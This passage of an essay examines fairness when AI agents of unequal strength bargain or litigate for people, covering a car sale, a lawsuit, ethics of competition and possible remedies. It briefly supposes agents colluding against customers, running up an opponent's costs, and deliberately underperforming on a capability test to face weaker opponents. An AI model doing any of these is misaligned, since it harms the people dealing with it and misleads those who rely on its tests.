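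Those sellers' agents were loyal. Each made more money for its principal by cooperating with its rivals, and the extra money would have come from customers. A rule that made every agent more loyal to its principal would not stop this.

Still, one vendor supplying both sides could have an advantage. In the earlier example, Hannah and the seller would both have done better if he had mentioned his move and her agent had not exploited it, but he had no reason to trust her agent. A vendor that supplied both agents could promise both users that neither agent would exploit such information, and could train the agents accordingly.

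The vendor could go further and let the two agents compare their principals' price limits. But Hannah and the seller would then have a reason to misstate those limits to their own agents, and some deals that would benefit them both would still fail, as they do with the mediator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof.

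## Is it unfair to win because one could pay for a better agent?

Hannah's stronger agent costs the man selling her the car $300 even if it never lies to him, and the builder's agent costs the café owner $12,500. But someone can lose money without being wronged. The baker's rival lost money too, and few people would say the baker treated him unfairly by wasting less bread. Whether the seller or the café owner has a moral complaint depends on what each could fairly expect.

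### The case for letting people buy skill

The simplest defence of Hannah is that the seller could have refused. Agmon (2020), in *Undercutting Justice*, describes the market as indifferent to who ends up with what, as long as every transaction is voluntary and free of fraud. By that standard, the seller has a right to refuse and not to be cheated, but no right to half the surplus. At $8,700 he is still $700 better off than if he had kept the car. Buyers and sellers have also always differed in skill. If Hannah had a sister in the car trade, she might have got the same price without paying for help, and hardly anyone would object.

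This defence doesn't work for the builder, because the café owner never agreed to a lawsuit and gains nothing from it.

Even in the car sale, consent justifies less than it seems to. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath quotes Arthur Applbaum, who points out that a used-car buyer may fully expect the dealer to lie about the car's defects without having agreed to the lie. Likewise, a seller who needs money by Friday and has only one offer hasn't agreed to every tactic the buyer might use to lower the price.

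Heath's own defence of competition relies on its benefits to people outside it. When one runner trains harder, the others have to do the same to keep up. If they all train equally, the most gifted runner still wins, and everyone has given up more of their time. The runners would be better off agreeing to train less, but spectators enjoy the results. Similarly, shops would earn more if none of them cut prices, but price cuts help buyers, and everyone can tell from competitive prices which goods are scarce. So a petrol station owner may lower his prices without asking how he would like it if the station across the street did the same.

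According to Heath, competition is healthy when it benefits outsiders more than it harms the competitors, and this limits what competitors may do. After Hungary privatised its food production, paprika makers began grinding old paint, much of it containing lead, into the spice to improve its colour, and others copied them to keep up. Rauterberg (2016), reviewing Heath's later book, summarises his view as a duty to maximise shareholders' wealth "if, and only if" doing so makes society as a whole more efficient.

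### Does that defence cover haggling?

Heath writes about firms, but his question about who else benefits can also be asked about Hannah. If she pays $8,700 instead of $9,000, probably nobody outside the sale benefits, since the same car goes to the same person. Competition requires at least one more buyer or seller, and Heath notes that a single buyer and a single seller may fail to get the largest possible benefit from trading with each other.

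Suppose another buyer offers the seller $8,950. Hannah then has to pay at least that much, however good her agent is, so the upgrade saves her at most $50. Heath's argument is therefore strongest when a better agent has little effect on the price. When her agent can take $300 from the seller, there is too little competition to produce the public benefits that would justify taking it.

Heath's standard also doesn't determine how to divide the surplus. His rules rest on Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, as the review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. If Hannah buys the car, every price from $8,000 to $10,000 is efficient. The standard can rule out a bluff that might lose the sale, but it doesn't favor $8,700 over $9,000 or the reverse. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*,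 object more generally that Heath's approach doesn't rule out significant harms, even in perfectly competitive markets.

A defender could reply that a rule requiring fair splits would be worse. Someone would have to find out each side's price limit, which both have a reason to misstate, and buyers might stop researching what a car is worth. That seems a good reason to let Hannah keep her $300. But this justifies the transfer by the difficulty of policing it, which is a weaker defense than saying the competition was good for everyone.

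The lawsuit is easier to judge by Heath's standard because outsiders do have a stake in it. An agent that finds a missing invoice helps the court reach the right result. An agent that keeps requesting documents to run up the café owner's costs is gaming, Heath's term for using a tactic that the rules allow but that defeats their purpose. His example is athletes without asthma who take asthma drugs to improve their performance.

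### Why courts may be different

There is no correct price for the car between Hannah's limit and the seller's, but a lawsuit is supposed to have a correct result, because the café owner either owes the builder $90,000 or doesn't.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer built on this difference in "The Equalization of Legal Resources" (1988). According to *Leveling Down Legal Resources* (2024), he argued that in civil cases the law should reduce the richer side's resources to match the poorer side's, because courts would then reach just results more often.

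Agmon explains how unequal representation could lead courts to wrong conclusions. In the adversarial system used in Britain and the United States, the judge mostly listens while the two sides present the evidence and arguments. The usual defence is that each side makes the best case for itself and the biases cancel out, which leaves the judge well placed to find the truth. That requires both sides to have representation that is adequate and similar in quality, and a market in lawyers guarantees neither.

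Equality alone isn't enough for Agmon. He compares a trial in which both sides have poor representation to a coin toss, which treats them equally but gives nobody a reason to trust the result. Judges could make up for a weak lawyer, and Agmon cites a survey suggesting they already do. But then the judge is partly doing an advocate's job, and keeping the two jobs separate was one of the reasons for having an adversarial system.

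Agmon thinks money is unlikely to change the outcome of a case where the evidence and the law are clear, and he doesn't claim that the rich can simply buy verdicts. He also points out that even committed defenders of free markets, such as Hayek and Nozick, don't propose turning the courts into a market.

His later article, *Two Concepts of Competition* (2022), helps explain why a lawsuit differs from competition between bakers. In "parallel competition", each competitor does as well as possible on a separate path, and the public benefits from their combined efforts. In "friction competition", the benefit comes from the clash itself. Bakers compete mostly in parallel, so customers can gain when one baker improves even if her rival doesn't. Litigants clash, and if one is too weak to challenge the other, the court loses the benefit the clash was meant to produce. Haggling over a car is also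 a clash, but nobody relies on it to discover what the car ought to cost.

### Would equal agents make courts more accurate?

*Leveling Down Legal Resources* disputes the claim that equality makes courts more accurate. In its example, a court with equally matched litigants gets 80% of its cases right, and the rich and poor sides each deserve to win half the time. Then the rich side gets better lawyers and wins 60% of cases instead of 50%. Accuracy falls to 70% if the rich side deserved to lose all the extra cases it wins, and rises to 90% if it would otherwise have lost them all by mistake. The article considers it more plausible that good lawyers mainly prevent mistakes, but acknowledges that this is an intuition.

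The contest model from the café owner's lawsuit gives an intermediate answer. Suppose the evidence makes each dollar spent by the side in the right count four times as much as a dollar spent by the other side. With equal agents, the side in the right wins 80% of the time. The right-hand column shows what happens if the richer side's agent is twice as effective.

| | Equal agents | Richer side has the better agent |
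|---|---|---|
| Court reaches the right result | 80% | 78% |
| Richer side loses when it should win | 20% | 11% |
| Poorer side loses when it should win | 20% | 33% |

The better agent helps the richer side win both cases it deserves to win and cases it doesn't, so accuracy hardly changes. But the poorer side now loses cases it should win three times as often as the richer side does. In this model, at least, the complaint about fairness is much stronger than the complaint about accuracy. Agmon also makes the fairness complaint, arguing that courts should treat like cases alike. Two café owners with identical evidence could get different judgments because only one of them faced a builder with a better agent.

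In the model, accuracy returns to 80% if both sides upgrade, because only their relative strength counts. If Agmon is right, it could rise above that, since a judge learns more from two good cases than from two bad ones. Giving everyone better agents would then do more for justice than holding everyone to the standard agent.

### When holding back the winner helps the loser

Holding people back has an obvious drawback, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. *Giving Up Levelling Down* (Brown, 2003) describes it as a problem for people who think equality is good in itself, because they have to see some value in equality even when the only way to achieve it is to make the better-off worse off. For example, if a rule stopped Hannah's agent from repairing her accounts, she would be equal to neighbours whose accounts are also a mess, but nobody would gain.

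Some philosophers, including Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, argue that positional goods are different because one person's advantage lowers the value of what others have (Brighouse shared their draft paper in a 2004 blog post, *More on Positional Goods*). If the job applicant with the better letter gives it up, her three rivals' chances recover.

Caring about people's absolute well-being therefore gives one a reason to want positional goods shared more equally, as *Priority and Position* argues, even if one doesn't value equality for its own sake. Cass (2023) explains that the argument is also a reply to people who would rather give priority to the worst-off, or ensure everyone has enough, than aim for equality.

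The next table applies this to the car sale and the lawsuit. It uses the earlier figures to show what happens if the person with the stronger agent has to go back to the standard one.

| Whose upgrade is undone | Effect on them | Effect on the other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah's, if the sale is certain with either agent | −$300 | +$300 | $0 |
| Hannah's, if the chance of a deal falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | −$470 | +$70 | −$400 |
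| Hannah's, if the chance of a deal falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | −$570 | −$30 | −$600 |
| The builder's | −$17,500 | +$12,500 | −$5,000 |

The first row is the only one where the other side gains everything the upgraded side gives up. In the third row, the seller also loses, because the sale depended on the stronger agent. This is the kind of levelling down that critics object to. An agent's bargaining strength is only partly positional, since the agent can also find deals that would otherwise fail.

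The café owner gains a lot, but the builder loses more, because evenly matched sides spend more on fighting. The case for a limit is stronger if both would otherwise upgrade, because agreeing to use standard agents would save each of them a fee. They would then be like the runners who would all prefer to train less. But if better agents on both sides also made judgments more accurate, such an agreement could harm everyone else who relies on the courts.

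All this assumes that the side with the better agent is also richer. If Hannah is a nurse and the seller is a large dealership, her agent moves $300 to the side with less money, and a rule against strong agents would protect the dealership.

A private seller may also be able to afford an agent as good as Hannah's. Even a $100 monthly plan costs less than the $300 he lost, and someone selling an $8,000 car could probably find the money. Agmon asks only that litigants have an equal *opportunity* to get equal representation, since no system can make every lawyer equally good. By that standard, the seller had an equal opportunity, provided he knew that the choice of agent mattered. Equal opportunity is harder to achieve in litigation, because a rich company can keep paying for more agents, experts and investigations long after a café owner has run out of money.

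### What is new about AI agents?

People already live with large inequalities in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Sharp and colleagues ask whether AI agents call for a stricter standard, because they can act on their own and in large numbers. They don't answer the question, but they divide agentic inequality into three dimensions that help to show what is at stake:

- **Availability** is whether someone can get and use an agent at all. The agent has to be on sale and legal where they live, and they have to be able to afford it, understand it and use it in their own language.
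- **Quality** includes intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and data, and disposition. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run.

A car seller with no agent is at a disadvantage in availability, while the café owner with a weaker model is at a disadvantage in quality. A debt collector that sends a thousand agents after a thousand debtors has an advantage in quantity, even if each debtor has an equally good agent. Narrowing one of these gaps can leave another unchanged. Sharp and colleagues note that intelligence may get cheaper while a few companies still control the data and services that agents need.

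Quantity is the least familiar of the three, because even a talented human negotiator can handle only so many sales. Suppose a dealer buys 2,000 cars a year from private sellers, and its agents save $300 on each. The dealer gains $600,000, but no seller has lost enough to make a dispute worthwhile. Sharp and colleagues point out that the law is poorly suited to this kind of harm, which can build up from many small disadvantages without any one clear wrong.

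The ability to copy AI models also removes one source of unfairness. The best trial lawyer in town can't represent both the builder and the café owner, so whoever hires her first deprives the other of her help. The same model can work for both of them, and for everyone else in town, as long as the vendor has enough computing capacity.

People may also not know they lost, as seemed to happen to the users with weaker agents in Project Deal. That undermines the defence based on consent. If a seller can't tell that Hannah's agent is outclassing his, he has no reason to get a better one or look for another buyer, so the competition that might have protected him never starts.

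Hidden transfers existed before AI agents, though. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said its price tests were random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report.

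The article also cites a study of more than 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber's share of fares rose from around 25% to 29%. Uber could see both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip, but the passenger and driver each saw only their own amount. Uber said it didn't recognise the study's numbers.

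Neither case involved an agent bargaining for an individual, and people who lose to a charming human haggler often don't notice either. But in both cases a company could see how the money was divided. Candelon and colleagues cite the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that people put up with market prices partly because nobody in particular sets them. If a vendor's software influences thousands of prices, people know whom to blame, which is a reason to expect more openness from the vendor than from Hannah's sister in the car trade.

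### Could cheap agents make things fairer?

So far, the comparison has been with a world where both sides have the standard agent. But many people have never had anyone skilled to act for them. According to The New Republic's *Socialized Law*, a 2009 study found one legal-aid lawyer for every 6,415 poor Americans and one private lawyer for every 429 better-off people.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, or find other customers with the same complaint and help them act together. Sharp and colleagues add that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because they can't manage the paperwork.

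This could reduce inequality even if the best agents keep pulling ahead. Suppose the café owner has no help, and the builder's lawyer makes each of his dollars count eight times as much as hers. In the contest model, she wins 11% of the time. Now suppose AI makes her four times as effective as before, while the builder's effectiveness rises from eight to twelve. The gap between them grows from seven to eight, but she wins 25% of the time because her effectiveness grew by a larger proportion than his. If AI had instead doubled her effectiveness and tripled his, she would win only 8% of the time.

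There is some evidence that AI helps weaker performers catch up. Sharp and colleagues cite workplace studies in which less experienced staff gained the most from it. But those staff used AI as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt the result will carry over to agents that do the whole job themselves. They also expect people with few alternatives to depend more on their agents, which leaves those people more exposed when an agent is bad or stops working.

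Cheap agents can help only if other companies let them use their services. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and a federal judge blocked the browser from doing so. According to Candelon and colleagues, an appeals court overturned that order in August 2026, reasoning that the user is the one visiting the store. The case continues. Pattison and colleagues, one of whom works for the AI company Imbue, think that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be free to send an agent instead.

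Sharp and colleagues discuss a more ambitious idea called universal basic agency, under which every citizen is entitled, as a matter of justice, to access to a sufficiently good agent, even if others have better ones. Such an agent may be all that someone needs to answer a mistaken debt claim, but it would help the café owner less. If the builder's agent is four times as effective as hers, she wins only one in five cases where the two sides are otherwise equally strong, however good her agent is by past standards.

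Pattison and colleagues accept the early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out in negotiations. But they expect agents to weaken large online platforms' hold over their users, and they call it an "open question" whether agentic inequality is worse than the kinds that already exist.

More data would help, but part of the disagreement is about what to compare. With a one-dollar AI agent, the café owner may do far better than she would have alone, but still worse than if the builder had used the same agent. Her improvement over going alone is a reason to welcome cheap agents. But she can still complain that a court, which is supposed to decide who is right, gave the builder better odds because he paid for a better agent.

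The seller of Hannah's car has a weaker complaint, since nobody owed him $9,000. He could have matched her agent for very little money, but he would have needed to know it was worth doing.

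## What could limit the transfer without making agents worse?

The man selling Hannah's car can protect himself without any new law by advertising a firm price and refusing to haggle. Even a stronger agent then can't bargain the price down.

But a firm price gives the advantage to whoever sets it. Suppose the seller knows only that a buyer's limit could be anywhere from $7,000 to $11,000, with every figure equally likely. At a price of p, his expected gain is

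(p − 8,000) × (11,000 − p) / 4,000

The seller's best price is $9,500. Hannah buys the car and gains $500, half of what an even split would have given her. If the range is $5,000 to $15,000, his best price is $11,500, Hannah doesn't buy, and the two of them lose the $2,000 they would have gained together from a sale. A stronger agent could also help a seller choose the price, so part of the contest would move from haggling to setting the price.

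A single price also rules out useful trades, such as a discount for collecting the car by Friday. The seller can avoid this by advertising the car at $9,000, or $8,550 for anyone who collects it by Friday. Hannah takes the second offer, because it saves her $450 and rearranging her week costs her $200. She and the seller each gain $1,250, as they would from splitting the larger surplus equally. Posted prices work well for standard goods in shops, but less well for supply contracts, because the seller can't list every useful combination of terms in advance.

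### Auctions, races and matching

When several people want the same thing, a marketplace can choose rules that make outguessing rivals useless. A second-price auction does this for items like the painting without hindering useful work, but it doesn't stop bidders from colluding or from knowing more than their rivals about something like an oil field.

Budish and colleagues proposed a similar fix for the race between stock traders. An exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then run a single auction, so being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for years before it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

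A restaurant could also collect requests for its last table and then auction it, but richer diners would have an advantage. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division was fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle.

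If Hannah and the stranger each had 100 credits a month for restaurant bookings, the table would go to whoever would give up more other bookings for it. Speed and wealth wouldn't matter. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, however, that stronger agents may still bid more cleverly. The booking site would also have to stop people from collecting credits under false names. So far, the evidence for such schemes comes from early proof-of-concept studies.

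Agents could make some fair procedures easier to use. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents allow new market designs by making it easier to find out what people want. One of its examples is deferred acceptance, a method for matching applicants to jobs. Each applicant proposes to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then propose to their next choices, and the process repeats until nobody has a proposal left to make.

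Under this method, no applicant can do better by misstating her preferences, so a cleverer agent gains nothing by ranking jobs strategically. American hospitals already use a version of it to fill training posts. It is rare elsewhere partly because few people want to rank thousands of jobs, a chore that Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take over. But employers still have to rank the applicants, so a better cover letter can push someone else down the list.

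Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add fees or limits to deal with floods of applications and posts. A $1 fee per application would cost someone $5 to apply for five jobs, but $5,000 to have an agent apply for 5,000. The fee would reduce the number of applications without making agents write worse ones, though it would also put off some good applicants who are short of money. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit.

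### Changing the rules in court

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers, but in England the loser usually also pays much of the winner's costs. The English rule would help the café owner against a claim with no merit. A plaintiff with almost no chance of winning would risk having to pay the owner's $5,000 legal bill, so the owner would have little reason to settle for $4,000. The rule wouldn't deter a plaintiff who couldn't pay.

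In a closer case, the rule can make things worse. Take the builder's $90,000 lawsuit and suppose the loser has to repay a share of what the winner spent. With equal agents, the contest model gives

spending by each side = 90,000 / (4 × (1 − share repaid))

If the loser must pay half of the winner's costs, each side spends $45,000 instead of $22,500, because it expects to recover some of the money if it wins. An agent that is twice as effective also becomes more valuable, raising the builder's chance of winning to 73%, compared with 67% when each side pays its own costs, because he now outspends the owner too. England reduces this problem by fixing the amount a winner can recover in many claims worth up to £100,000.

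Limits on filings deal more directly with volume. American federal courts normally allow each side ten depositions (interviews under oath) and limit the length of written arguments. If both agents can fill the allowance, the more productive one saves its principal money but can't overwhelm the other side with filings. It can still write a better argument, which may help the judge. A strict limit could keep out important evidence in a complicated case, so judges need to be able to relax it.

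### A good agent for everyone

Better rules do little for someone who has no agent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests that governments or charities pay for basic agents, as governments pay for public defenders. He also proposes vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, that would cover legal representation or healthcare choices but not garage parking disputes. Another option is a general allowance of computing power, which people could use for whatever matters to them.

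This approach doesn't weaken anyone's agent, and it can help the other side. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, replacing a poor negotiator with a competent one saved so many deals that the opponents also gained. It needn't be expensive. At late November 2026 prices, a hundred sessions like the one-hour coding session in Anthropic's example would cost $33 per person a year with Sonnet and $108 with Fable. For small disputes, a public scheme could probably afford a model close to the best.

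A fixed public allowance is harder to make work in large disputes. Krier expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that spending could rise with the stakes if more computing improves an agent's performance. A company fighting over $10 million might run its agent thousands of times, which the allowance wouldn't match. Shahidi and colleagues expect each extra run to help less than the one before, which would still limit the gap.

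Governments would also have to choose between providing an agent and subsidising private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Someone disputing a tax bill might also hesitate to use an agent supplied by the government. Vouchers for private agents avoid both problems, but they leave people dependent on vendors whose interests may differ from theirs. Vendors' free plans already provide a rough minimum level of access, with the same drawback.

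### Disclosing and matching agents

A free agent only helps a seller who realises he needs one. Suppose agents had to state their model and effort setting before they bargained. The seller of the car would see that Hannah's agent was stronger than his, and he could upgrade for about a dollar. If that brought the price back to $9,000, Hannah's upgrade would gain her nothing in the negotiation. She would have less reason to buy a better agent for haggling, but the rule wouldn't affect her reasons for using one to do her accounts.

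Disclosure could also backfire. Hannah's agent would learn that the seller's agent was weak and might open with a lower offer. The model's name can mislead, since a small Google model bargained better than GPT-5.5 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A score from a bargaining test would be more useful than the name. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how free and premium agents compare on standard tasks, which could produce such scores.

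Pattison and colleagues mention the more restrictive idea of using credentials to ensure that agents deal only with others of similar capability. Tomašev and colleagues describe how digital credentials work in general. A marketplace or testing body signs a certificate about an agent, the agent presents it, and the other side checks the signature and decides whether to trust the issuer.

Matching would prevent the $300 transfer from the seller to Hannah, but it could also prevent the sale. If the seller has only a standard agent and no other buyer, he gives up a $700 gain to avoid getting $300 less than he might have. An agent could also deliberately do badly on the test to qualify for weaker opponents. And matching can't do much for the café owner, who doesn't choose who sues her. Pattison and colleagues cite matching as a proposal and don't expect the problem to be easy to solve.

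### May a business refuse to deal with an agent?

In the United States, a website is usually allowed to block AI agents. Pattison and colleagues explain that websites can ban automated access in their terms of service, and that competition law generally doesn't oblige a company to help its rivals. An agent that gets around a site's technical barriers may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, though the August 2026 appeal ruling in favour of Perplexity's shopping browser has made it less certain how far that law reaches.

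A company that claims to offer open access while secretly blocking agents takes a bigger risk. Pattison and colleagues argue that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could treat this as deception. They want new laws to go further and allow restrictions only to prevent concrete harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, not to protect a company's competitive position. Under that principle, a dealership could hardly turn away Hannah's agent for being better than its own, so open access conflicts with matching opponents. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act, which Pattison and colleagues consider close to their proposals.

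Zach Shefska, whose company CarEdge sells an AI agent that negotiates car purchases, takes a middle position. Interviewed for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), he says businesses shouldn't have to negotiate with every agent and may check that an agent has its user's authority. But he thinks a dealership that would give a person a written price needs a good reason to withhold it from that person's agent. Some companies are admitting agents on their own terms. Walmart is building a system for approved shopping agents, and Sierra and Meta are developing a shared protocol for recognising authorised agents.

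Older laws cover the basics of AI models transacting for people. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is a little too strong.

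The EU's AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*). Under the EU's updated identity rules, a digital wallet can carry proof of what a user has authorised an agent to do, and payment law requires strong checks on the customer's identity. From these disclosures and checks, the seller could learn that Hannah's agent is a machine with authority to buy his car, but not how well it bargains.

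Licensing could fill that gap. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need certification similar to that of American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price for their clients. That would mainly protect the people who use agents, and a duty to get the best price could make an agent bargain harder. But a register of certified agents would give regulators a way to enforce disclosure. Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of banning transactions with unregistered agents.

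### One agent for both sides

Hannah and the seller could also share a neutral agent. It would have no reason to push the price either way, and the seller could safely tell it that he was moving abroad. Shahidi and colleagues describe a related arrangement for a job applicant who wants to ask about maternity leave without hinting at her plans. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every lawful question, asking about leave reveals nothing about her.

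A neutral agent still needs people to report their price limits honestly. Krier describes a version for homeowners deciding whether to accept a new building nearby. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that honesty is the owners' best strategy, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway.

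That is true only if an owner can't influence the common price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the software sets the common price at the highest figure they report. The most the developer will pay in total is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200,000. If the third owner answers honestly, a deal leaves her no better off. She does best by claiming about $48,300, which gains her about $18,300 if the deal goes through but cuts the chance of a deal from 55% to about 28%.

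The software can remove this temptation by setting the price without using anyone's limit. For the car, it could use the average price of recent sales and let each side accept or refuse. Neither side could then gain by lying, and bargaining skill would not matter. But a deal would fail whenever the two limits were both above the price or both below it. If each limit could be anywhere from $5,000 to $15,000, a fixed price of $10,000 would capture 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best procedure in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example.

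A marketplace could make a neutral agent the default, but a user with a strong agent of her own would have a reason to opt out. Cybersettle, an American service launched in 1998, did something similar for insurance claims. It compared sealed offers and demands and split the difference when they were close enough. Insurers could still gain by offering less than they were willing to pay, and claimants by demanding more than they were willing to accept.

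### The same model in every contest

A vendor could instead keep the two agents separate but run both on the same model whenever their principals were competing. Hannah would lose her advantage over the seller but keep the stronger agent for her accounts. Two of the Project Deal markets worked this way, although only for comparison. Participants said they would pay for a similar service, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold*. A vendor might therefore be able to charge for the marketplace instead of the better agent.

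Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee equal shares. When Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 to both sides, the seller still did better. Users could still choose different effort settings and instructions, or switch to another vendor. Vendors could prevent switching by all adopting the same policy, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell might break competition law.

The vendor also has to recognise a contest, but a request for a cover letter may not show how many vacancies there are. Hannah could also split the job, asking the stronger agent to study local car prices and then having a standard agent use the results to haggle. The vendor would see the contest only after the stronger agent had done much of the work.

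Even a fairly accurate detector would restrict a lot of harmless work. Suppose one task in 20 is a contest, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of contests and 90% of other tasks. Out of 1,000 tasks, it would correctly flag 45 contests and wrongly flag 95 other tasks, so about two thirds of the restrictions would protect nobody. Sharp and colleagues similarly worry that legal caps on agents' power could hold back innovation.

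A perfect detector wouldn't solve the problem either, because most negotiations both increase the total surplus and divide it. Suppose that only a stronger agent would think of collecting the car by Friday, and that doing so raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,500. For the table, suppose also that equally strong agents split the surplus evenly and that every sale goes through.

| Who has the stronger agent | Hannah gains | Seller gains | Total |
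|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah only | $1,625 | $875 | $2,500 |
| Neither | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | $1,250 | $1,250 | $2,500 |

Moving Hannah down to the standard agent costs her $625 and gives the seller only $125 more, because they miss the Friday collection. If two standard agents also failed to close one sale in five, the seller's average gain would be $800, less than the $875 he gets when facing her stronger agent.

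Moving the seller up avoids this loss. He gains $375, all of it from Hannah, and the total stays at $2,500. The extra computing would cost about a dollar, but the vendor would be giving away an advantage it currently sells.
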